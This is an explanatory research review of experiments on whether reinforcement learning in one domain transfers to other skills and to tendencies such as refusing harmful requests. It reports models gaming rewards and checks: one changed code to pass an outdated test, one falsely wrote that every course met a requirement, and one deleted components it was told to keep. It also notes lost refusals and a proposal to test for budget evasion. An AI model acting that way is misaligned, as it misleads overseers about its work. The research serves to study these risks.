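Huan and colleagues also compared training methods using the same model and problems. They trained three copies of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The first copy learned by GRPO, with 16 attempts per problem and a reward for correct answers. The other two learned to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, after the researchers removed any that reached a wrong answer. One of these copies imitated solutions with long reasoning, and the other imitated short solutions. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of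 correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
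| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |

Among the reasoning tests, the methods differed most clearly on programming, where reinforcement learning on mathematics added 11 points and both copies trained by imitation lost at least 6. On science questions, imitating long reasoning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. Instruction-following scores barely changed under reinforcement learning and fell by 27 or 28 points under imitation. In one example, the copies were asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email. The reinforcement-trained copy did both. The copy that had imitated long reasoning discussed what the request might mean, repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote the email.

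The reinforcement-trained copy had also changed much less. On instruction-following prompts, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.019, against 0.283 for the copy trained on short solutions. The researchers had switched off the penalty for drifting from the original, so it can't explain the difference. One explanation is that on-policy training only reweights text the model already writes. A simpler one is that the learning rate, which scales each update, was 50 times higher for the copies trained by imitation.

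A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds further comparisons and settles on the first explanation, concluding that on-policy training is the key to transfer whether the signal comes from reinforcement or supervised learning. So the reward may matter less than whether the model trains on its own text. This weakens any argument that rewarding outcomes is uniquely likely to produce broad changes.

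### What the Transferability Index measures

To summarise such results in one number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each group of tests g, they first average the relative gains:

ΔR_g = average over tests in g of (score after − score before) / score before

The index then compares that with the relative gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

A value of 100 means scores on the other tests improved by the same relative amount as mathematics scores, and a negative value means scores on the other tests fell.

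For the reinforcement-trained copy, the relative gains on the four other reasoning tests are 0.35 for science, 0.37 for programming, 0.07 for healthcare and 5.11 for planning. Planning accounts for 87% of the total gain on these four tests because its starting score was so low that a 55-point rise is a fivefold gain. The four gains average 1.48, compared with 1.76 for the four mathematics tests, so the index is 83.9. Without the planning test, the index is 15.

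The same calculation gives 85.7 for the copy that imitated long reasoning, slightly above the reinforcement-trained one, but −0.5 when planning is excluded. The copy that imitated short solutions scores 741.5, the highest of the three, mainly because the index divides by the improvement in mathematics and this copy barely improved. A model can therefore score high on transfer because it learned little of the subject it was trained on.

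Small starting scores cause a similar problem in the audit. Its highest index for tests that need little reasoning was 104.5, for a model with 1.5 billion weights whose CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. That model got slightly worse at following instructions.

The published table also contains errors. It gives the reinforcement-trained copy an index of 79.6, but that copy's scores yield 83.9. It gives the same copy an average of 60.0 on the other reasoning tests, but the four scores average 51.0. The printed index for the copy that imitated long reasoning is 68.6, which is also its planning score and may be a copying error. The remaining indices for the three copies agree with the test scores to within rounding.

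Plain averages are more informative here. On the three reasoning tests other than planning, the model averaged 36.6% before training and 46.2% after reinforcement learning, while the two copies trained by imitation averaged 37.5% and 35.7%. Reinforcement learning has a real advantage on these tests, but they cover code and exam questions. The copies trained by imitation did slightly better on planning, the only test that bears on agency.

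### Learning how to answer

The planning score comes from ACPBench, a set of questions about standard planning problems, such as which action is possible in a given situation. Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model scored 10.7%, which is worse than random guessing on any multiple-choice test with nine or fewer options. Much of the time, the model was almost certainly failing to give an answer that the scoring program could recognise.

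Two comparisons suggest that most of the 55-point jump on the planning test reflects the difference between a model that continues documents and one that answers questions. The copy that imitated short solutions improved only from about 28% to 32% in mathematics, yet it had the best planning score of the three, so better mathematical reasoning can't explain much of its planning gain. Qwen's own assistant, built from the same pretrained model, scored 64.3% on the planning test when answering without extended reasoning, about the same as the reinforcement-trained copy. These scores are not enough to determine exactly how much of the jump comes from this difference. Showing the original model a few examples of the required format before each question would give a fairer baseline.

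Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, observed format learning during training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 competition mathematics problems and tested copies of it at intervals. On HumanEval, a programming test, the model scored 58.5% before training, 7.3% after one pass through the problems, and 81.1% after five. Such swings are implausible as changes in programming ability, and the researchers attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run picked up the response format. They also found that a larger pretrained model often wrote the characters for a line break instead of an actual line break. Fixing this before scoring raised its result on another programming test from 9.8% to 43.1% without any further training.

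Starting from a model that already follows instructions should remove much of this effect. When Yin and colleagues applied the same recipe to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its HumanEval score rose only 1.8 points, from 54.9% to 56.7%, compared with 24 points for the pretrained Qwen model. The two models differ in other ways, and the Llama model also gained less in mathematics, so format may not explain the whole difference.

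Better formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement either. Yin and colleagues sorted the Qwen model's mistakes on MATH500 into reasoning errors and correct reasoning with a badly presented answer. Before training, only 1.8% of all responses were correctly reasoned but badly presented. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% with training, so the model got better at mathematics on that test.

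In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to disprove false statements in undergraduate algebra and analysis. They trained it first by imitation and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, so the effects of the two stages can be separated. On MATH-500, a set of ordinary problems that were not in the training, the model's score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the low starting score largely to the model not following the template for stating answers, which it learned during imitation. They consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a cleaner test because the original model already presented its answers properly there. It scored 83% at the start, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. The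 total gain was therefore 52 points on MATH-500 but only 5 on GSM8K. The smaller figure is probably closer to what reinforcement learning added in reasoning, although a model that starts at 83% has less room to improve.

### How far the gains reach

For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that each generate endless puzzles of one type and check the answers. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised its algebra score by 22 points, although the model improved little at the games themselves.

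Other combinations of training and test subjects had almost no effect. Algebra training raised the games score from 8.4% to 9.2%, and logic training lowered it to 7.6%. Both algebra and games training slightly reduced scores on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text. The training reward was 1.0 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for correct formatting, and rewards rose sharply at the start as the models learned the format. The reported test scores count only correct answers, but the checker may miss a correct answer that is badly formatted. This may partly explain the starting geometry score of 0.8% and the planning score of 10.7%.

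The results least favourable to transfer between subjects come from *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared 18 reinforcement-trained models with their starting models on 16 tests and found an average gain of 2.9 points in the subjects the models were trained on and an average loss of 3.2 points elsewhere. The results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in its own subject and lost 23 outside it, while another gained about 24 points in both.

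Their own training runs are easier to interpret. They trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or a mixture of other subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests and lost 1.8 points on everything else taken together. Outside mathematics, it improved at programming but got worse on questions about law, finance, medicine and fact checking. The gap between gains inside and outside mathematics widened during training and then levelled off. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the starting model, the gains were 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, so a loss outside the subject isn't inevitable.

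Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps from fixed rules, whereas a legal question may require a judgement about which facts matter. Huan and colleagues' results fit this explanation loosely, since scores rose by under 3 points on healthcare exams and by 11 on programming. The results on science questions fit less well, because scores rose by 15 points in the same experiment but did not improve in Yin and colleagues' mathematics run on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model.

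Differences in the starting models may explain much of the disagreement between the optimistic and the sceptical studies. Hu and colleagues, who found less transfer, chose models that could already follow basic instructions, and their main runs began with one that had learned to reason from a stronger model. Huan and colleagues began with a pretrained model that could do neither reliably, which left more for format learning to contribute. But the model in the sceptical runs was also about a tenth of the size, and nobody has yet varied size and starting point separately on the same set of tests.

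A reversed experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that transfer is not particular to training on mathematics. They trained another copy of the 4-billion-weight model on 5,000 everyday chat prompts, of which only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each response without a reference answer. This copy reached 79.2% on MATH500, against 79.8% for the copy trained on mathematics, and matched it on HumanEval. As few as 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain.

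Training on mathematics still gave better results on the hardest competition problems, with 14.3% on AIME against 11.7%. Otherwise, the choice of training material made little difference. Perhaps any such training strengthens the same general habits of careful work. Or perhaps the model had already acquired the ability in pretraining, and a little further training of almost any kind was enough to elicit it.

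### New ability or better use of old ability

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues published what became the standard objection to claims that reinforcement learning teaches models to reason. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew, often into the hundreds, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On this view, training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already produce, and the model loses some others.

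A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 32 attempts, the original model solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The trained model almost always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so its average is about 50%.

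Not all later results fit what Yue and colleagues found. Yin and colleagues had the 4-billion-weight model and a copy trained on mathematics attempt each of 90 AIME problems 32 times. The original solved 30 problems at least once, and the trained copy solved 35. The trained copy led at every number of attempts they reported. On the 2026 exam alone, however, the original overtook the trained copy, solving 11 of 30 problems to its 9, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Differences of a few problems are too small to settle much, and 32 attempts may be too few for the original to overtake the trained copy overall.

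Zouak and colleagues' results from their two training stages are closer to Yue's. In one run, reinforcement learning raised their model's success rate at finding counterexamples from 35% to 50% with one attempt, but only from 64% to 68% with eight. Training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *DeepSeekMath* had reported something similar in 2024.

Stojanovski and colleagues, by contrast, see a sign that training can create an ability from scratch. In their games category, a model that had solved nothing reached 3.3% after training on other games. With three runs on 50 problems each, that is about five correct answers. Getting none right in 150 attempts is also quite compatible with a true success rate of 1% or 2%, so the model may have had a slight ability before training.

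Pass@k also counts correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, and these become more likely with more attempts. Asking whether a model could already produce a solution before training is also too crude, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense it always could. In practice, the size of that probability matters. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 90% per step, it completes the task 35% of the time. The old model could sometimes do each step, but for any user the ability to finish the task is new.

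Yue and colleagues' objection matters more for planning than for the other parts of agency. It applies much more to the skills that narrow training can add to a model than to the habits it can change, because a propensity is a matter of how often a model does something. If training made a model look for ways around its grader in one attempt in three, up from one in a thousand, the increase would be a concern even though the behaviour was already there.

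### A habit that depended on the reward

Zouak and colleagues measured one such habit. They made each false statement by removing a condition from a true theorem. The model could either write a counterexample as a line of Python or decline by writing "NONE". A program checked whether the counterexample met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion. Every training statement was false, so declining never earned a reward.

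The next test used 347 true theorems, for which the right response is to decline to give a counterexample. The original model got 27% right, mostly because it ran out of space before reaching a verdict. After imitation training, it got none right because it had learned to produce something in the form of a counterexample whatever the statement was.

The outcome depended on a detail of the reward. One version rewarded any answer that made the conclusion false, even if it violated a remaining condition, and gave zero for any other answer or for declining. The other version also gave partial credit for meeting the remaining conditions. An answer that met all of them but didn't make the conclusion false scored 0.35, while declining scored −0.20. Models trained on the two versions found counterexamples about equally often, 46% and 49% of the time on average over four runs. But the model trained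 without partial credit recognised 66% of the true theorems, while the model trained with it recognised 33%.

The two models were therefore nearly equal in capability but differed in their propensity to guess, because partial credit had rewarded a bad guess more than no answer. The difference also appeared on statements unlike any in the training, but when the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the gap shrank from 33 points to 4, well within the variation between runs. The habit showed up clearly only when the prompt resembled the training prompts. This result fits the view of Soares's critics better, since they expect learned tendencies to stay tied to familiar situations, although a small model's reluctance to say "NONE" is very different from the tendencies they were arguing about.

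### Planning on paper

These experiments provide more evidence about planning than about the other three parts of agency, but even that evidence is thin. The best sign of a real improvement is in Huan and colleagues' audit, where DAPO-Qwen-32B, an openly available model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 86.1% on the planning questions. The pretrained model it came from scored 42.1%, but the fairer comparison is with the ordinary assistant from the same family, which can already answer multiple-choice questions and scored 72.1%. The 14-point lead over that assistant is hard to explain by question format alone. However, imitation can work nearly as well, since OpenThinker2-32B, which was made by training that same assistant on written solutions, scored 83.2%.

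Practice in long reasoning seems to help a model answer questions about plans, and reinforcement learning isn't the only way to provide it. Stojanovski and colleagues group planning with games and puzzles, the category in which algebra training left performance almost unchanged, so their results are a reason not to expect too much from mathematics in particular.

Each ACPBench question describes a situation, and the model picks from a choice of answers. It never has to carry out a plan, notice that a step has failed and find another way, which is the skill that Soares's argument is about. The other tests have the same limit, and Yin and colleagues explicitly leave long tasks with many actions to future work. None of the tests lets the model take spare permissions or computing power, or checks whether it carries a goal from one question to the next. A model could become much more inclined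 to do either without any change in these scores.

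## Experiments that train models to act over many steps

Several groups have trained models on multi-step tasks in one setting and tested them in others. Their results range from worse performance in every new setting to clear gains in work the training didn't include.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In WebShop, the model searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a request. In ALFWorld, it does simulated household chores such as slicing an apple. In the puzzle Sokoban, it must push a box to a target without getting the box stuck. SciWorld simulates a school-level science laboratory. Its actions resemble ALFWorld's, but its procedures are longer and need special equipment.

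The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld or WebShop, so the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then did three GRPO runs for each environment, each lasting 150 steps. The table gives success rates in percent, with the environment used for training in brackets.

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
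|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

Each model improved a lot on the tasks it trained on, but all 12 scores on other tasks fell. Laboratory training lowered those scores the least, by an average of 2.2 points, and household training lowered them the most, by 6.7. Even the laboratory model got slightly worse at household chores, which involve many of the same actions.

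In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues saw performance in unseen environments drop as training went on. Their longer laboratory run shows the same pattern. Extending training from 150 to 240 steps roughly doubled the model's gain in the laboratory, but the average drop in other environments grew from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment with five environments and found small gains outside the training environment. Their two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, improved by an average of 51 and 41 points in the environment they trained in, and by 3.3 and 3.4 points in the others. Of the 40 scores in unseen environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. Training in ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 34.3%, but lowered the score of the other group's Llama model from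 38.3% to 30.5%.

The Llama model may have been more prone to forgetting because it had only just learned some of the tasks in the tests. In a second series of experiments, Liu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and gave the model 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which brought its score there to 34.4%. Further training in ALFWorld or Sokoban then cut that score to about 15%. But forgetting doesn't explain everything. Xi and colleagues trained a model fully in WebShop and then in a crafting game, and its WebShop score only fell from 86.5% to 86.3%. The two groups used different families of models, and nobody has yet found out which difference between the studies explains their results.

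The largest changes in Xi and colleagues' results have fairly specific causes and don't look like a general rise or fall in agency. Training on questions that need a search engine raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because both tasks depend on writing good search queries. Training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, lowered the same score to 10.3%. The researchers think the model came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without one.

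### Which environments do the least damage

Liu and colleagues found that two properties of a training environment were associated with smaller losses in other environments. The first was the amount of information in each state, measured by the length of the state's description, which averaged 3,114 characters in Sokoban, 3,063 in WebShop, 2,851 in SciWorld and 1,572 in ALFWorld. The second was planning complexity, or how long a chain of actions a task needs. They measured this by the average length of the starting model's attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps, and got 44.0 in Sokoban, 43.5 in SciWorld, 42.0 in ALFWorld and 33.9 in WebShop.

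Sokoban and SciWorld, the two least damaging environments, rate fairly high on both the amount the model has to read and the planning required. WebShop gives the model plenty to read but needs less planning, and ALFWorld gives it much less to read. Realism didn't seem to help, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved laboratory skills better than training on ALFWorld's realistic household chores.

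Four environments are too few to establish this, and Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. The planning measure is also hard to distinguish from difficulty. It counts failures as 50 steps, so it ranks the environments in the same order as the starting model's failure rate does. ALFWorld's planning score is only 1.5 steps below SciWorld's, a gap too small to explain much.

The evidence about information is better, because Liu and colleagues deliberately changed the information in the state. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Across both series, this improved 11 of the 15 scores in unseen environments, lowered three and left one unchanged. The largest improvement in the main series was in the ALFWorld score of the model trained in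 WebShop, which was 25.8% with the distractions and 17.0% without them. It was the only one of the nine scores in that series to end above the starting model's, so the distractions mostly protected skills the model already had.

Written reasoning also affected how well training transferred to other environments. When the researchers trained the model in ALFWorld without letting it reason before acting, it still reached 73% there but scored only 1% in WebShop, compared with 30.5% with reasoning. A model that acts directly can apparently learn behavior that works in one environment and is useless in another. There were exceptions, including a model trained in WebShop that did better at Sokoban without reasoning.

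If these patterns hold more widely, training on a narrow subject could still have broad effects. Laboratory work can involve long instrument readings, irrelevant measurements and plans that depend on earlier results, and these features may matter more than the fact that every task is about chemistry.

### From office work to software

The strongest evidence of multi-step skill transferring to a different kind of work comes from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and planning. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the final state of the files and services against a list of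 criteria and based the reward on the fraction met.

Although none of the training tasks involved software engineering, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 repair tasks in real code repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On 40 office tasks held back from training, its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5%.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro amounts to about 42 tasks. Ritchie and colleagues report that the trained model newly solved 77, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original model had solved. The difference between 77 and 35 is too large to be explained by chance variation between tasks. But training also changed which tasks the model could solve, and the researchers examined only the ones it newly solved.

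The researchers attribute the gain to what they call goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track through a long task. In their account, an agent works in a loop in which it sets a goal, acts, updates its picture of the situation and compares that picture with the goal. It splits a large goal into smaller ones, each with its own loop. When the researchers mapped one successful attempt at an office task, they found 53 of these loops, nested up to ten levels deep.

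Four behaviours keep the loops working. Goal formation means choosing an immediate target that serves the larger task. State construction means gathering and retaining the relevant facts. Goal stability means keeping to the larger requirements while working on a local problem. Verification means getting evidence that the intended result was achieved.

One of the paired cases shows a failure of goal stability. The task was to plan a student's courses, all of which had to be at second-year level. The original model noted this requirement and correctly rejected a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added that same course to the plan and wrote that every course met the requirement. The trained model chose a second-year English course and moved another course to lighten the overloaded semester.

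Ritchie and colleagues give a similar example from software. The task required a parser to preserve certain control characters. The original model wrote the code correctly, but then encountered an outdated test that checked for the old behaviour and changed its code to pass the test. The trained model preserved the characters, as the task required.

Counts over all 731 pairs of attempts avoid the bias of choosing cases from the trained model's successes. The share of attempts that ran a formal software test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model made slightly fewer calls to read and search files, and the share of retrieved material that was a repeat fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. The average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. These figures support the claim that training improved verification and, less directly, state construction. The researchers found no such count for goal stability,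 the behaviour closest to the persistence that Soares discusses, so the evidence for it is limited to selected cases.

### Other explanations for the office result

Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once. They didn't remove any feature of the tasks to see whether the gain would disappear, and they didn't compare training on office tasks with an equal amount of software training. They list greater persistence and better instruction following among other possible explanations for the gain.

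Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at the same office tasks, because the original succeeded too rarely for reinforcement learning to get started. The model could have learned the habit of testing from those demonstrations. Nobody measured it between the two stages, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning in particular.

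A companion paper on the same training run, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), gives further reason for caution. It states that the training tasks included work in terminals and with bash, a command language that programmers use regularly. The subject matter of SWE-Bench Pro was new, but the model had already used some of the tools in training.

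The companion paper also describes a minimum reward for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria could still earn up to 0.40: 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using a variety of tools. Directly rewarding the model for trying and finishing could account for some of the gain on tasks the original model had barely attempted. It can't easily explain why the trained model ran more software tests while making fewer retrieval calls, since the reward contained no term for testing.

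An earlier version of the training rewarded partial stretches of an attempt, but the researchers abandoned it because the model learned to do well on those stretches instead of completing the task. In the final version, more passes through the same 363 tasks eventually made performance worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that a few hundred expert-written tasks can improve a model broadly, and no outside group has repeated the experiment. The studies by Liu and Xi, who have no such interest, found much less transfer. However, their models were at least 15 times smaller, and each trained in a single environment, whereas the office collection covered 27 categories of work. A trick that depends on one spreadsheet library would help with only a few of the office tasks, so general habits had more chance to earn reward. This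 variety also means that the office training was less narrow than training on mathematics problems.

### Longer jobs, fewer steps

In Surge AI's later coding experiment, published in October 2026, Mehta and colleagues skipped the supervised stage and used only reinforcement learning. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks in code repositories and terminals. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the result passed. On the repository tasks, the reward was zero if the model broke anything that had worked before.

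Scores rose on all six benchmarks. The test furthest from the training was SWE-Marathon, in which the model must build complete software systems, with up to ten hours allowed for some of them. No training task was on that scale, and the model also had to work in an unfamiliar harness. It completed 5 of the 20 tasks, up from 1. Chance could explain that gain (p = 0.089), but it is very unlikely to explain the improvement across the five independent sets of tasks (p < 0.001).

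The trained model did this in fewer steps. The median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. In other experiments, attempts became much longer. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. Its average output grew from 13,000 to 33,000 tokens in software repair and from under 3,000 to about 40,000 in web research, where it had previously tended to answer from the first search result. Steps and tokens aren't the same unit, but training seems to move models towards whatever amount of effort is rewarded, rather than simply making them keep going for longer.

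Most of the original coding model's failures on one benchmark were near misses, with the median failed attempt passing 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In the pairs that Mehta and colleagues read, the model typically dropped one requirement partway through or checked its work against its own mistaken assumption.

In one of those pairs, from scientific computing, the task was to write a program that solves equations in two dimensions, without a reference solution. The original model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver and tested it on data that rested on the same assumption, so the test could not reveal the error. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used that input and solution as an independent check. The check exposed an instability, which the model dealt with before submitting.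 The training contained no tasks about such equations, but every training task had a hidden grader and no reference solution.

Xi and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in their small environments. They used another language model to classify their trained agents' errors, and in every setting more than 10% of the errors came from sticking to a first conclusion without checking it further. Their tasks reward a short run of correct actions. In BabyAI, for example, training on the easier tasks cut the smaller model's average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Whether reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens checking appears to depend on whether the task rewards checking more than speed.

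These experiments make it likely that skill at seeing a task through can transfer between domains when the training requires that skill. They support one part of Soares's argument, since the habit of returning to the main requirement after a setback did seem to extend beyond the setbacks in training. They don't support the idea that the model acquires a target of its own. In the published cases, the model kept to the requirement in the prompt, and its target changed when the prompt changed from a course plan to a parser. This matches the redirectable competence Christiano described.

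### Whether scientific training would do the same

Most reinforcement learning on science and mathematics ends with a single answer, but adding a tool brings it a little closer to multi-step work. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems alone and let it run Python code up to ten times per problem. On a set of questions from many subjects, the untrained model scored 60.4% without the tool and 52.3% with it. After training, it scored 73.6% with the tool. Some of this gain comes from learning to call the tool properly, for which the model received a separate reward.

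*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) also trained on mathematics alone and reports gains of up to 14.5% on tests that included scientific computation and programming. In both experiments, tool use learned in mathematics carried over to other subjects. But the tests outside mathematics mostly require a single answer or program, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can manage a long project.

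Tool skills may also be more tied to their field than the office study suggests. When *SciAgentGym* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the tools of one scientific discipline, the model improved in other sciences too. Fine-tuning the same model on everyday tools such as web search and calendars made it worse at scientific tasks. *SciAgentGym* attributes the difference to habits such as checking constraints and numerical precision, which the model learned only from the scientific tools.

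A model can also become very good at simulated laboratory work without being strong in general. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 57.0 in the simulated laboratory SciWorld, where OpenAI's much more general o3 scored 41.5. Every model tested, including the trained one, scored zero on the part of SciWorld that involves mixing chemicals.

*Openhagen Worlds* comes closest to a direct test. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated experiments in two separate ways. In the first, the model repeatedly learned from successful attempts, mostly its own but some from larger models. Its success rate on three puzzle families it had never trained on rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. Some of that gain may reflect better formatting, because the share of attempts ending in an invalid action fell from 9.5% to 1.3% across the wider test set. The model's score on graduate-level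 science questions did not detectably fall.

The second way was reinforcement learning on simulated laboratory studies. The model's success rate on new laboratories of a kind used in training rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. On a broader set of laboratory data problems, the trained model scored 60.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model with a larger token budget, scored 84.9%. These results show improvement within experimental science, but neither model was tested on a code repository or an office task.

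The missing experiment would use reinforcement learning to train a model only on long laboratory studies, in which it chooses each measurement and its earlier mistakes affect later steps, and then test it on tasks unrelated to science. It would need at least three comparison copies of the same starting model. One would receive the finished measurements from the same studies and give a single answer. Another would learn by imitating the main model's successful attempts. The third would train on office tasks with the same amount of computing. No model should be rewarded for effort alone, and the researchers should repeat each run several times.

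If the laboratory model then repaired more software than the copy that only analysed finished data, that would show that acting over many steps matters and the scientific content alone isn't enough. If the imitating copy did just as well, the benefit would come from the attempts themselves, not the reinforcement. If the office copy matched both, the subject would hardly matter. The tests would have to be large, since a gain of 5.8 points means 42 more tasks solved on SWE-Bench Pro but only about one more on SWE-Marathon.

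The experimenters should also measure what the trained models do with opportunities they don't need, which none of these studies did. *Openhagen Worlds* already gives its agents a fixed budget of measurements, so a researcher could leave open a way around that limit and see which agents use it. The October coding study gives a small hint of what to expect. In one task, the original model removed unwanted movement from a set of web pages partly by deleting two components it had been told to keep, while the trained model preserved them. Mehta and colleagues link this restraint to the rule that a model lost the whole reward if it broke existing behaviour. A laboratory model trained without a comparable penalty would not have had that reason to learn restraint.

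## Experiments on what training does to a model's tendencies

Most of the experiments so far measured what models can do, but fewer have looked at what they tend to do after training, starting with whether they still refuse harmful requests.

### Refusals after mathematics training

Cho and colleagues predict from their covariance argument that rewarding correct answers won't change a model's refusals if safety and correctness are unrelated. To test this, they compared six models trained by reinforcement learning with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. Five were trained on mathematics and one on code. One of the six had 32 billion parameters and the rest had 7 billion. For contrast, they included two 32-billion-parameter models, OpenThinker and s1.1, that had learned mathematics by imitating written solutions.

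Every model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. The largest, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 requests of many kinds, and the others cover hate speech, polarising topics, physical safety and harmful questions. One grading program scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful), and another judged whether it was harmful. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the harm score by 0.02 and the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points. Imitation raised them by 0.83 and 24.8 points.

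The table shows the four 32-billion-parameter models. The last column combines the rates for the five collections.

| Model | AIME 2024 score | Harmful answers, I-BeaverTails | Harmful answers, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.3% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Imitation (OpenThinker) | 60.0% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Imitation (s1.1) | 53.3% | 50.3% | 44.1% |

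The overall average hides the rise in the second row, which is too large to put down to chance. Four of the six reinforcement-trained models gave harmful answers to I-BeaverTails more often than their starting models did, by an average of 2.8 points. The overall average fell because of the other two, which were trained from a specialised mathematics model. That model had given harmful answers to 63% of these requests before training, so there were few refusals for training to remove.

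The imitation-trained models also learned far more mathematics. The reinforcement-trained model solved only one more of the 30 AIME problems than it had before training. Its starting model already scored 95.5% on GSM8K, which Cho and colleagues name as their training data, and they stopped training early. When nearly every attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning hardly changes the weights. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its refusals, so this comparison can't show that the training method caused the difference in refusals.

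Better evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that another group had trained by reinforcement learning. Its score on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2%, while its share of harmful answers went from 26.0% to 28.6%, a change that could be due to chance. A model can apparently learn a good deal of mathematics this way without losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

But how often a model refuses harmful requests is a narrow measure of its tendencies. A model answering these requests has no tools, spare resources or grader to fool, so it could refuse all of them and still tamper with the tests for a program it was asked to write.

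### Training with a loophole

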